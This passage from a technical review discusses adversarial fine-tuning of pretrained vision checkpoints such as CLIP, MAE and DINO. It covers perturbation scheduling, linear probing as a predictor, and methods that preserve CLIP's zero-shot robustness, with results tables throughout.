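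Checkpoints that need few changes should do best under these conditions, and robust checkpoints took the top four places by Borda score. The best sum score was 7.73, from a robust ConvNeXt-T with classic training. This is 61% below the best 50-epoch score, 19.79, although the paper describes the 50-epoch score as 61% higher.

The robust checkpoints' lead is less clear by sum score. A standard supervised Swin-B came second with 7.27. With TRADES, the standard ImageNet-1k ConvNeXt-B scored 6.42, compared with 3.35 for its robust version.

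The Borda score is less reliable in such short runs. A network that assigns every image to the same class would get a sum score of about 0.55 on these six datasets, or more if that class is common. Its accuracy doesn't drop under attack, so it can outrank a network that has learned the task but whose accuracy under attack falls to zero. This may be why the CLIP ViT-B with classic training came 14th of 80 by Borda score with a sum score of 0.74, one place behind the Swin-B that scored 7.27.

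These are the sum scores for four ViT-B checkpoints. The probing columns come from a third set of runs, in which Heuillet and colleagues trained only the final layer for 50 epochs, also on adversarially perturbed images.

| Pretraining and loss | Full, 5 epochs | Probing, 50 epochs | Full, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, TRADES | 4.90 | 6.61 | 12.83 |
| Supervised ImageNet-1k, TRADES | 4.17 | 4.34 | 12.50 |
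| MAE, TRADES | 0.67 | 0.87 | 10.92 |
| DINO, TRADES | 0.35 | 0.56 | 5.33 |
| CLIP, classic | 0.74 | 3.84 | 8.55 |
| Supervised ImageNet-1k, classic | 2.72 | 2.95 | 11.31 |
| MAE, classic | 1.53 | 0.69 | 10.65 |
| DINO, classic | 1.07 | 2.64 | 6.64 |

After five epochs with TRADES, CLIP had reached more than a third of its 50-epoch score and the supervised checkpoint exactly a third, while MAE and DINO had learned almost nothing. With classic training, only CLIP was near chance. Ngnawé and colleagues found that training on attacked pictures from the start delays learning the task, and the delay evidently depends on both the checkpoint and the loss.

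CLIP or supervised pretraining with TRADES is the safest choice among these four for a plain ViT fine-tuned for a few epochs, but the scores are low. CLIP's 4.90 corresponds to an average accuracy of 16% across conditions that include clean images.

The ranking of starting points also changed with longer fine-tuning on the ConvNeXt-B. After five epochs of TRADES, supervised ImageNet-1k led with 6.42, followed by ImageNet-21k with 5.78 and CLIP on LAION-2B with 4.63. After 50 epochs, the two models with broader pretraining, ImageNet-21k and CLIP, were both about three points ahead of ImageNet-1k.

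### Why a masked autoencoder may need longer

MAE's features are harder to use without further training than those of MoCo v3 or DINO, but full fine-tuning removes the deficit. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists ImageNet linear-probing accuracies for base-size ViTs of 68.0% for MAE, 76.7% for MoCo v3 and 78.2% for DINO.

Training just the last layers recovers much of the missing accuracy. He and colleagues raised a large MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0% by training only its last block along with the classifier. Training only half of that block gave 79.1%. MoCo v3 was more accurate than MAE under linear probing but less accurate whenever some blocks were trained, by 2.6 points with four blocks. MAE's features seem to contain the information needed to separate classes, but not in a form that a single linear layer can use.

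Masked autoencoders (MAEs) also need many labelled images to fine-tune well. In *Improving Masked Autoencoders by Learning Where to Mask* (2023), an MAE reached 83.3% accuracy when fully fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, but only 79.0% on 30% of it (about 380,000 images). *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) trained the last block of several MAEs on very few labelled images. The base-size network reached between 25.0% and 51.1% accuracy, and the largest did no better than guessing.

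Presumably, then, an MAE has to reorganise its last layers before it can classify anything, and a few updates on adversarial images are not enough. This is an inference, since none of these measurements involved attacks, but it fits MAE's rise from 0.67 to 10.92 between five and 50 epochs of TRADES.

This explanation doesn't easily account for DINO. Its features are the easiest of the three to separate with a linear layer, yet it was also at chance after five epochs of TRADES and still far behind after 50. Something else must have slowed DINO, perhaps the training settings, and it could have slowed MAE too.

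### Linear probing as a cheap predictor

Heuillet and colleagues recommend linear probing as a low-compute way to guess which checkpoints will do well after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, especially with TRADES. Their published sum scores support this for TRADES. Across the forty checkpoints, those scores give a rank correlation with the 50-epoch results of about 0.77 for linear probing and 0.52 for five epochs of full fine-tuning.

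Probing helps predict the score after full fine-tuning, even though a linear probe on a standard checkpoint has almost no robustness. The sum score also counts accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures, so a probe with 75% accuracy on clean pictures, 58% on corrupted ones and zero under every attack would score 8.0, close to the best standard checkpoints in the probing runs. The probe probably measures how well the features suit the new task, which is a fair guide to the fine-tuned score.

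Probing misranks some checkpoints, including MAE, which was 37th of the forty in the probing runs with TRADES and 24th after full fine-tuning. Someone using probing to draw up a shortlist would have dropped MAE in favour of a small Swin that scored 5.82 but ranked below it after full fine-tuning. The tiny CoaT rose from 35th to 12th. With classic training, probing also ranked the four ViT-B checkpoints in the wrong order, putting CLIP first and MAE last.

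Adversarial probing also saves little computing time. By the compute model above, probing for 50 epochs with a ten-step attack takes 21 units for every 23 that full fine-tuning takes, a saving of 9%. Five epochs of full fine-tuning save 90% but predict less well.

A probe trained without attacks would take about 4% of the compute of full adversarial fine-tuning, and less if the researcher computed the frozen features once and stored them. If the probe's predictive value comes from clean and corrupted pictures, this version might work nearly as well. Training the last block too, again without attacks, would probably be fairer to MAE. No study seems to have tested whether either method predicts robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning.

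### Robust accuracy at each level of compute

Results at 5 and 50 epochs give only two points on the curve of robust accuracy against compute. No published study appears to plot that curve for each pretraining objective, so nobody knows how much compute MAE needs to catch up with supervised pretraining, or whether CLIP's early lead with TRADES lasts beyond 50 epochs.

Researchers have drawn such curves for adversarial training in general. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used similar curves to choose the network size and the amount of data for a given budget. A network with 79 million weights scored about one point higher under AutoAttack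 than the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and the same training budget. Neither study separates its results by pretraining objective.

The missing experiment would take little compute on a small dataset. Fine-tuning the four ViT-B checkpoints on cars for 5, 15, 50 and 150 epochs with a ten-step attack would take about 67 million passes, slightly fewer than one five-epoch run on ImageNet. Trying ten learning rates for each run would bring the total to about that of a single 50-epoch run on ImageNet.

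## Raising the perturbation gradually changes the ranking

Ngnawé and colleagues found that when adversarial fine-tuning starts from a standard checkpoint and uses the full perturbation from the first update, the network's accuracy often stays near chance for most of training. Even 50 epochs can then be too few. When they instead started with no perturbation and raised it gradually, the average robust accuracy of all six checkpoints improved. The two CLIP checkpoints gained the most and overtook supervised checkpoints of the same architecture.

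Ngnawé and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026. They fine-tuned four supervised and two CLIP checkpoints for 50 epochs on aircraft, cars, birds, dogs and Caltech256. They used classic adversarial training at 4/255, as in the earlier fixed-perturbation results, and again at 8/255.

### Why learning starts late

In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. With a fixed perturbation of 4/255, accuracy did not pass 5% until around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on cars, and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Larger perturbations lengthened the delay, and in some runs accuracy never passed 5%.

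Ngnawé and colleagues tested the supervised ViT-B and Swin-B at perturbations from 1/255 to 9/255 and found that longer delays went with larger losses of clean accuracy (correlation above 0.9). Even a perturbation of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and 4/255 lowered it by at least 10.

The correlation doesn't prove that the delay causes the poor result, because a difficult dataset could cause both. But the delay could plausibly hurt the result, because the learning rate in these runs falls to zero along a cosine curve. It is at about half its peak by epoch 25 and about 16% by epoch 37. A network that starts to learn the classes at epoch 37 has 13 epochs left and can take only small steps in them. All the runs lasted 50 epochs, so the experiment can't show how much a longer run would recover.

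When Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned the Swin-B on cars at a fixed 4/255, the loss on attacked pictures hardly fell for the first 20 epochs, and the loss on clean pictures was almost equal to it. This suggests that during the delay the network was giving much the same answer to every picture, since an attack can't do much to an answer that barely depends on the picture. Their explanation is that the attack distorts the features the network needs for the new task before it has learned to use them.

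The problem does not occur on easy tasks. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the Swin-B reached 97.2% clean and 85.1% robust accuracy with a fixed perturbation of 4/255. Raising the perturbation gradually added only 1.5 points to clean accuracy and 0.4 points to robust accuracy.

### The schedule

Ngnawé and colleagues call their method Epsilon-Scheduling. If ε_g is the target perturbation, the perturbation used in epoch t is ε(t) = α(t)ε_g, where

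$$\alpha(t) = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\right)\right)$$

The network trains on clean images until epoch 12 (T₁). The perturbation then rises linearly until epoch 37 (T₂) and stays at its target for the rest of training. With a target of 4/255, it reaches 1.3/255 at epoch 20 and 2.1/255 at epoch 25.

Both numbers come from the Swin-B on aircraft, one of the worst failures at a fixed perturbation. It reached 90% of its final accuracy at epoch 11 in ordinary fine-tuning, and the average delay at a fixed perturbation was about 37 epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues used the same two numbers for every checkpoint and dataset, so they did not choose the schedule to suit CLIP. They also tuned the learning rate and weight decay only for the fixed runs and reused those values with the schedule, which if anything favours the fixed runs.

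A scheduled run also needs about a fifth fewer passes than a fixed one if the training code skips the seven-step attack while the perturbation is zero.

Earlier papers had already used gradual increases in adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) raised the perturbation linearly over the first 20 epochs when training a small vision transformer from random weights, and both clean and robust accuracy improved. It also noted that gradual increases had not helped ResNets, and suggested that they help networks with few built-in assumptions about images. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) used a perturbation of 4/255 for every training image until epoch 80, then gave each image its own perturbation size. Clean accuracy rose from 84.4% to 86.9%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.9% to 54.2%.

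Mo and colleagues had already started from a pretrained model on ImageNet and gradually strengthened the attack. Ngnawé and colleagues added a phase with no attack and compared checkpoints with different pretraining.

### Expected robustness

They also introduced a measure called expected robustness. Clean accuracy describes a network that nobody attacks, and robust accuracy describes one that always faces the largest allowed attack. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target:

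$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}(f) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)\, d\varepsilon$$

In practice, they measured accuracy at steps of 1/255 and joined the points with straight lines. Suppose a network scores 80%, 70%, 60%, 48% and 38% at perturbations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 255. Each end value counts half, so the network's expected robustness is (40 + 70 + 60 + 48 + 19)/4, or about 59%.

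The measure is useful for comparing two networks when one has better clean accuracy and the other has better robust accuracy. But it treats every perturbation size as equally likely, and an attacker who can change pixels by 4/255 has little reason to stop at 1/255. Accuracy at the full perturbation is therefore still more relevant for deliberate attacks.

### CLIP overtakes supervised pretraining

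The table gives averages over the five datasets. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step APGD at the perturbation used in training.

| Checkpoint | Fixed, 4/255 | Scheduled, 4/255 | Fixed, 8/255 | Scheduled, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 37.3 / 16.9 | 71.0 / 22.7 | 15.6 / 5.8 | 63.9 / 11.6 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 12.7 / 5.7 | 73.8 / 39.1 | 8.6 / 3.1 | 68.6 / 24.9 |
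| ConvNeXt-B, supervised | 61.1 / 37.6 | 84.1 / 45.7 | 19.8 / 9.6 | 79.0 / 28.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 24.1 / 14.4 | 80.7 / 49.1 | 14.0 / 7.4 | 76.4 / 32.2 |
| Swin-B, supervised | 56.4 / 32.1 | 79.8 / 39.5 | 35.6 / 14.2 | 72.6 / 22.9 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 37.3 / 17.0 | 67.8 / 20.1 | 22.9 / 8.8 | 55.6 / 10.5 |

On the ViT-B at 4/255, CLIP went from 11.2 points behind the supervised checkpoint in robust accuracy to 16.5 points ahead, and it also took a small lead in clean accuracy. On the ConvNeXt-B, CLIP went from 23.2 points behind in robust accuracy to 3.4 ahead, but the supervised checkpoint kept a 3.3-point lead in clean accuracy. The order is the same at 8/255.

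The two ConvNeXts have almost equal expected robustness. The supervised one leads 66.6% to 65.9% at 4/255, and the CLIP one leads 54.9% to 54.1% at 8/255. The CLIP ViT leads the other ViT by about 11 points at both perturbation sizes.

At 4/255, the schedule gave lower robust accuracy than the fixed perturbation in nine of the 30 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. All nine involve supervised checkpoints on Caltech256, birds or dogs, where the fixed runs had mostly worked. For example, the supervised ConvNeXt reached 31.6% on dogs with a fixed perturbation and 26.3% with the schedule. Choosing the better method for each dataset would give the supervised ConvNeXt an average of 47.2% and reduce CLIP's lead from 3.4 points to 1.9. On the ViT-B, CLIP would still lead by 15.6 points.

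*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* reported that the CLIP ViT-B was about 20 points less robust than the supervised one on Caltech256 at 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues used the same split of the dataset and found the same order with a fixed perturbation, at 7.3% for CLIP and 19.5% for the supervised checkpoint. The schedule also reversed this result, raising CLIP to 33.7% and the supervised checkpoint to 26.9%. The features that CLIP learned were evidently usable at 8/255, even on a dataset with few pictures per class, but the fixed perturbation had prevented the network from using them.

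### CLIP's lead by dataset

The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the scheduled results at 4/255, again clean then robust.

| Dataset | ViT-B, supervised | ViT-B, CLIP | ConvNeXt-B, supervised | ConvNeXt-B, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 58.6 / 13.2 | 69.8 / 33.9 | 78.4 / 38.0 | 81.7 / 50.7 |
| Cars | 73.4 / 19.1 | 86.7 / 58.6 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Caltech256 | 78.7 / 41.7 | 74.8 / 46.6 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 81.2 / 52.7 |
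| Birds | 73.4 / 23.6 | 74.4 / 35.7 | 85.2 / 45.0 | 79.1 / 42.1 |
| Dogs | 70.7 / 15.7 | 63.2 / 20.9 | 78.4 / 26.3 | 70.9 / 25.9 |

On the ConvNeXt-B, CLIP's lead comes entirely from cars and aircraft, where it is 16.4 and 12.7 points more robust. The supervised checkpoint is 8.8 points more robust on Caltech256 and 2.9 on birds, and the two are nearly equal on dogs. Without cars, CLIP's average lead falls to 0.2 points at 4/255 and 0.3 at 8/255. Treating the five datasets as a sample of possible tasks gives the 3.4-point lead a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the supervised checkpoint could easily have led on a different five.

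CLIP's advantage is broader on the ViT-B, where it has higher robust accuracy on all five datasets and still leads by an average of 10.7 points without cars. But the CLIP ViT-B was trained on about two billion captioned images and the supervised one on only 1.28 million labelled images, whereas the supervised ConvNeXt had also trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. The smaller gap on the ConvNeXt-B could be due to the architecture or to the better supervised checkpoint. The six did not include the best supervised ConvNeXt in the forty-checkpoint benchmark, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21k alone.

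Overlap between the pretraining images and the downstream tasks is a likely reason for the pattern, but this is an inference because Ngnawé and colleagues did not measure that overlap. The web has many photographs of cars and aircraft with captions that name the exact model, often posted by car sellers or people who photograph planes as a hobby. The two datasets test the ability to distinguish between such car and aircraft models, whereas ImageNet-1k has only broad classes for both, such as "sports car" and "airliner".

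The overlap favours the supervised checkpoints on dogs. ImageNet-1k includes well over a hundred dog breeds as classes, and the pictures in the dog dataset come from ImageNet, so the supervised networks have probably trained on some of the test pictures with the breed as the label. Caltech256 also consists largely of the kinds of everyday objects that ImageNet covers.

Overlap may not be the whole explanation. On cars, the CLIP ConvNeXt leads by only 2.0 points in clean accuracy but by 16.4 in robust accuracy. It keeps 82% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the supervised ConvNeXt keeps 65%. If CLIP simply recognized more car models, the clean gap should be larger. Perhaps its features place car models further apart, so that an attack of a given size changes fewer answers, but nobody has tested this. Pretraining a CLIP model on the same web pictures with the cars and aircraft removed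 could separate the effects.

### Scheduled standard checkpoints against robust ones

Ngnawé and colleagues repeated their experiment on three of the datasets, using robust checkpoints from the same public collection that Hua and colleagues used. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255.

| Network and dataset | Supervised, scheduled | CLIP, scheduled | Robust, fixed | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
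| ViT-B, aircraft | 13.2 | 33.9 | 43.3 | 34.8 |
| ViT-B, cars | 19.1 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 |
| ViT-B, Caltech256 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B, aircraft | 38.0 | 50.7 | 62.0 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B, cars | 57.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 63.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B, Caltech256 | 61.5 | 52.7 | 67.1 | 66.9 |

On cars, a standard CLIP checkpoint beat the robust checkpoint by 9.3 points on the ViT-B and 5.7 on the ConvNeXt-B, an exception to the earlier view that robust pretraining is indispensable. On aircraft and Caltech256, the robust checkpoints still beat the better standard checkpoint by 5.7 to 11.3 points.

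When the perturbation is raised gradually, clean accuracy is no longer much of a reason to prefer a robust checkpoint. On aircraft, the supervised and CLIP ConvNeXts reached only 7.6% and 3.1% with a fixed perturbation, but 78.4% and 81.7% with the schedule. The robust ConvNeXt reached 78.3% at a fixed 4/255.

Robust checkpoints generally reach higher robust accuracy without the schedule. On aircraft, the schedule lowered the robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy by 12.3 points and raised its clean accuracy by only 1.9. This is probably because 12 epochs of clean training undo some of the checkpoint's initial robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that the schedule still improves the expected robustness of robust checkpoints overall, but there are exceptions, such as the robust ConvNeXt on aircraft at 8/255, where it fell from 62.2% to 57.1%.

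### The same CLIP checkpoint at a fixed perturbation

These results seem to conflict with *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, in which the CLIP ConvNeXt-B was among the best checkpoints at a fixed perturbation of 4/255. Both studies used the same weights file, but the checkpoint learned almost nothing on aircraft or cars when Ngnawé and colleagues kept the perturbation fixed.

CLIP's best scores came from the TRADES loss. With TRADES, a model learns mainly from clean images at first, much as it does with the schedule. The CLIP ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B gained a lot from both. If the similarity is the reason, the schedule should add less to TRADES than to classic training, but Ngnawé and colleagues didn't combine the schedule with TRADES.

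TRADES can't explain everything, because the CLIP ConvNeXt also did reasonably well in the larger benchmark with classic training. The most likely remaining explanation is the search for settings, which the delay in learning would make unusually unreliable. Both studies used a search method that stops weak trials early. If clean accuracy stays near chance for 25 or 30 epochs, it barely separates good trials from bad ones during that time, so a search that ranks trials by clean accuracy, as Ngnawé and colleagues' did, may discard a good learning rate and keep a bad one. The larger benchmark ranked trials by their loss, which can fall slightly before accuracy changes and may be a better guide during those epochs.

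Ngnawé and colleagues also searched for only 30 minutes per configuration, compared with 140 minutes in the larger benchmark. They report that one fine-tuning run took between 15 minutes and an hour on four GPUs. If the search used the same hardware, 30 minutes was enough for at most two complete runs, and for less than one with the slowest networks.

Some of the fixed-perturbation runs also seem to have been unstable. Swin-B on cars at a fixed 8/255 has 13.2% clean and 5.6% robust accuracy in the main results, but 6.5% and 3.2% in the AutoAttack check. The scheduled figures agree in both places. Two runs with different random seeds would explain the mismatch, though the paper doesn't comment on it.

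So a fixed perturbation does not always ruin a CLIP checkpoint, and part of the schedule's large gain for CLIP probably comes from improving runs that had poor settings. The schedule is still useful to anyone with little time for tuning. With the same settings, the CLIP ConvNeXt reached 2.8% clean accuracy on cars at a fixed perturbation and 90.9% with the schedule. But the comparison between CLIP and supervised pretraining would be more convincing if each checkpoint had its own thorough search under the schedule, because every scheduled run uses settings that a short search picked for a different kind of training.

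### How much the result depends on the schedule

Ngnawé and colleagues varied T₁ and T₂ for the Swin-B on cars. The cells show clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| T₁ | T₂ | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed) | 60.2 / 31.9 | 6.5 / 3.2 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.7 / 40.2 | 36.2 / 10.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 / 40.3 | 75.4 / 19.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2 / 29.5 | 4.2 / 2.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 / 48.6 | 74.8 / 26.0 |
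| 12 | 12 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 / 47.3 | 78.1 / 26.6 |
| 12 | 37 (main experiments) | 84.7 / 43.2 | 78.0 / 23.5 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 / 35.8 | 81.1 / 16.6 |
| 25 | 37 | 84.0 / 39.5 | 78.4 / 21.0 |

The gradual increase matters more than the clean phase. A linear increase from the first epoch to the last, with no clean phase, gave results fairly close to those of the main schedule. Jumping from no perturbation to the full one at epoch 12 reduced accuracy to almost zero, and the network did not recover. An equally abrupt jump at epoch 5 did no better than a fixed perturbation.

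Moving T₂, the epoch when training reaches the full perturbation, from 37 to 30 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by 4.1 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Runs that reach the full perturbation later spend fewer epochs there, and the learning rate is very low by then.

The 4.1-point difference is larger than CLIP's 3.4-point lead on the ConvNeXt-B, so the order in robust accuracy could change again if the supervised ConvNeXt gained more from an earlier T₂ than CLIP did. The lead on the ViT-B is too large for a shift of this size to remove. Ngnawé and colleagues varied T₁ and T₂ only for the Swin-B, so there is no evidence on how CLIP responds to changing them.

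They also tried drawing the perturbation at random between zero and the target in each epoch. This averages half the target, about the same as the main schedule, but large perturbations can come early. The CLIP ConvNeXt then reached only 8.1% clean accuracy on cars at 4/255. A lower average therefore does not explain the schedule's success, and the order of the perturbations must matter.

An automatic version of the schedule starts raising the perturbation when accuracy on held-out images stops improving, and continues until the last epoch. For the supervised ConvNeXt on cars at 4/255, it gave 89.0% clean and 50.3% robust accuracy, compared with 88.9% and 57.7% for the main schedule. The lower robust accuracy fits the pattern in the table, since this version reaches the full perturbation only at the end.

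The main results rely on APGD alone, and Ngnawé and colleagues checked a few of them with AutoAttack. For the scheduled Swin-B at 4/255, switching to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 32.0% to 31.4% on aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on cars. At 8/255, the drop was less than a point on both datasets. APGD therefore gave a good estimate for this network. They did not check a CLIP checkpoint, which would have been the most useful one to check because CLIP kept an unusually large share of its accuracy under attack on cars. Covering the full range of perturbation sizes took at least four hours per network with AutoAttack and five minutes or less with APGD.

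### Masked autoencoders and DINO under a schedule

The six checkpoints include no masked autoencoder (MAE), no DINO checkpoint and no contrastive checkpoint other than CLIP, and no later study appears to have tested the schedule on these missing types. It could plausibly help all of them. For an MAE, 12 epochs on clean images would give the last layers time to adapt to recognition before adversarial perturbations are introduced.

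DINO scored very low in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, so it may have more to gain from a gradual schedule. The CLIP ViT-B looked just as unpromising when Ngnawé and colleagues trained it with a fixed perturbation, with an average robust accuracy of 5.7%, but the schedule raised that to 39.1%.

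## How much of CLIP's zero-shot ability survives

In most of the experiments so far, researchers discarded CLIP's text encoder, gave the image encoder a new final layer, and trained the network on the dataset they wanted to classify. With its text encoder, though, CLIP has a zero-shot ability that the other checkpoints lack. To keep this ability, researchers can freeze the text encoder, adversarially fine-tune the image encoder once, and then use the result on many datasets. However, the fine-tuning can reduce CLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

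### Text-guided fine-tuning at 1/255

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, set the pattern for later work with a loss called TeCoA. For a picture x of class y, it is

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\left(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))\right)}$$

where φ is the image encoder, ψ the frozen text encoder, and t_k a short text naming class k, such as "a photo of a dog". The attack chooses δ to raise the loss. This is classic adversarial training, except that the encoded class names replace the weights of a new final layer.

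The code repository *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (2023) reports the averages below for a base-size ViT with 32-by-32 patches (ViT-B/32), fine-tuned on ImageNet using a two-step attack at 1/255. The averages appear to cover ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

| Version of CLIP | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 6.6 |
| Standard adversarial training | 18.5 | 10.6 |
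| TeCoA, every weight of the image encoder | 56.0 | 38.2 |
| TeCoA, visual prompts only | 53.0 | 32.0 |

Standard adversarial training left CLIP with less than 30% of its clean accuracy, probably because nothing in it keeps the image features aligned with the text encodings. TeCoA kept 87%, but that share depends on the choice of datasets. When Schlarmann and colleagues tested the same TeCoA checkpoint on 13 datasets other than ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 50.3%, or 78% of the original CLIP's 64.1%.

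### Stronger perturbations

Schlarmann and colleagues worked mainly with a larger CLIP network (ViT-L/14) and with perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255. Their method, FARE, trains the network to give an attacked picture the same features that the original checkpoint gave the clean one. This is the label-free loss already described for DINO. They trained both FARE and TeCoA on ImageNet for two epochs and measured robust accuracy on 1,000 pictures per dataset, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

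| Fine-tuning | ε in training | ImageNet, clean | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, TeCoA raised clean accuracy by 5.3 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 13.1 points on the other datasets. FARE, which doesn't use the ImageNet labels, kept about seven points more zero-shot accuracy than TeCoA at each perturbation size. Doubling the perturbation size lowered zero-shot accuracy by 5.8 points for TeCoA and 5.9 for FARE.

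FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in robust accuracy at 4/255 comes from one dataset, PCAM. It contains medical images in only two classes, and the original CLIP scores 52.0% on it, barely better than guessing. Under attack, FARE scores 50.2% on PCAM and TeCoA scores 44.0%. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

The losses also varied widely across datasets. After FARE at 4/255, clean accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10, but from 77.9% to 63.8% in classifying car models. TeCoA reduced accuracy on the car task to 37.9%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, accuracy fell from 62.6% to about 20% with either method.

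### The share kept at 1/255 and at 4/255

Schlarmann and colleagues also trained FARE on the smaller ViT-B/32 at 1/255 and at 4/255, which allows a direct comparison. Zero-shot survival here means average clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning divided by the accuracy of the untouched checkpoint on the same 13 datasets:

$$\text{at } 1/255:\ \frac{60.5}{64.1} \approx 0.94 \qquad\qquad \text{at } 4/255:\ \frac{48.6}{64.1} \approx 0.76$$

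After adversarial fine-tuning, CLIP lost about 6% of its zero-shot accuracy on clean images when the training perturbation was 1/255, and 24% when it was 4/255. When an attacker also perturbed the test images by as much as in training, accuracy fell to 38.0% and 21.9% respectively, or 59% and 34% of the original CLIP's accuracy on clean images.

These ratios can't be compared with the survival ratios for fine-tuned classifiers, because those use ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset as their baseline. Lucky guesses also count as surviving ability in the zero-shot ratios. For example, in the larger network, FARE at 4/255 keeps 96% of CLIP's accuracy on PCAM, although neither model can do the task.

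Training settings affect the result too. With a learning rate ten times higher, the 4/255 run kept 69% instead of 76%, but gained about two points of robust accuracy. A larger network may help, since the ViT-L/14 kept 84% at 4/255.

### Captions in place of class names

TeCoA pulls every picture of a dog towards the same short text, whatever else the picture shows. It also uses a fixed list of 1,000 class names, so it doesn't protect the match between pictures and other text. CLIP's own training had neither limitation, because each picture came with its own caption and the captions covered far more than 1,000 subjects. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore continues CLIP's pretraining on attacked pictures. It uses a million captioned pictures from LAION-400M, a public web collection, because CLIP's training data is not public.

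Their method, AdvFLYP, uses CLIP's original loss, which is the average of two parts. For a batch of N pictures and captions, the part that picks the right caption for each picture is

$$L_{\text{caption}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between attacked picture i and caption j, and τ is the temperature. The other part picks the right picture for each caption in the same way, with s_ji in place of s_ij. The attack perturbs all the pictures in the batch together to raise the average of the two. The text encoder stays frozen, and when Xing and colleagues trained it as well, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

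The full version of AdvFLYP adds two penalties, one on changes in the image-caption matching probabilities and one on changes in the image features. Both measure how far the output of the network being fine-tuned for an attacked image is from its output for the clean image and from the original CLIP's output for the same attacked image.

The table gives averages over 14 datasets for a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned against a two-step attack at 1/255 and tested with AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. PMG-AFT is TeCoA with the penalty on probabilities.

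| Method | Fine-tuning data | Clean | Robust | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 62.0 | 0.1 | – |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 51.4 | 32.2 | 0.83 |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet | 54.3 | 33.9 | 0.87 |
| FARE | ImageNet | 59.5 | 21.0 | 0.96 |
| AdvFLYP | Web captions | 54.3 | 34.9 | 0.87 |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | Web captions | 55.8 | 37.7 | 0.90 |

AdvFLYP without penalties beat TeCoA by 2.9 points in clean accuracy and 2.8 in robust accuracy. The full version beat PMG-AFT by 1.6 and 3.8 points, respectively. Its largest gains in robust accuracy were more than 10 points, on CIFAR-10 and cars, but PMG-AFT did better on pet breeds and satellite images. Another ImageNet method, TGA-ZSR, looked competitive under PGD, with 37.9% robust accuracy, but had only 0.1% under AutoAttack.

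FARE kept the most clean accuracy, and its low robust accuracy here may be due to the training settings. Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE and TeCoA both had about 38% robust accuracy at 1/255, but here FARE is 11 points behind TeCoA. Xing and colleagues trained FARE with two attack steps instead of ten, and apparently with a learning rate ten times higher. If FARE had matched TeCoA again, it would have had about 32% robust accuracy and the best clean accuracy, and AdvFLYP's advantage would be much less clear.

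A later comparison found a similar pattern in clean accuracy. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained all the methods on CC3M, a set of captioned web images. FARE beat AdvFLYP on nine of eleven clean scores, and AdvFLYP beat TeCoA on all eleven.

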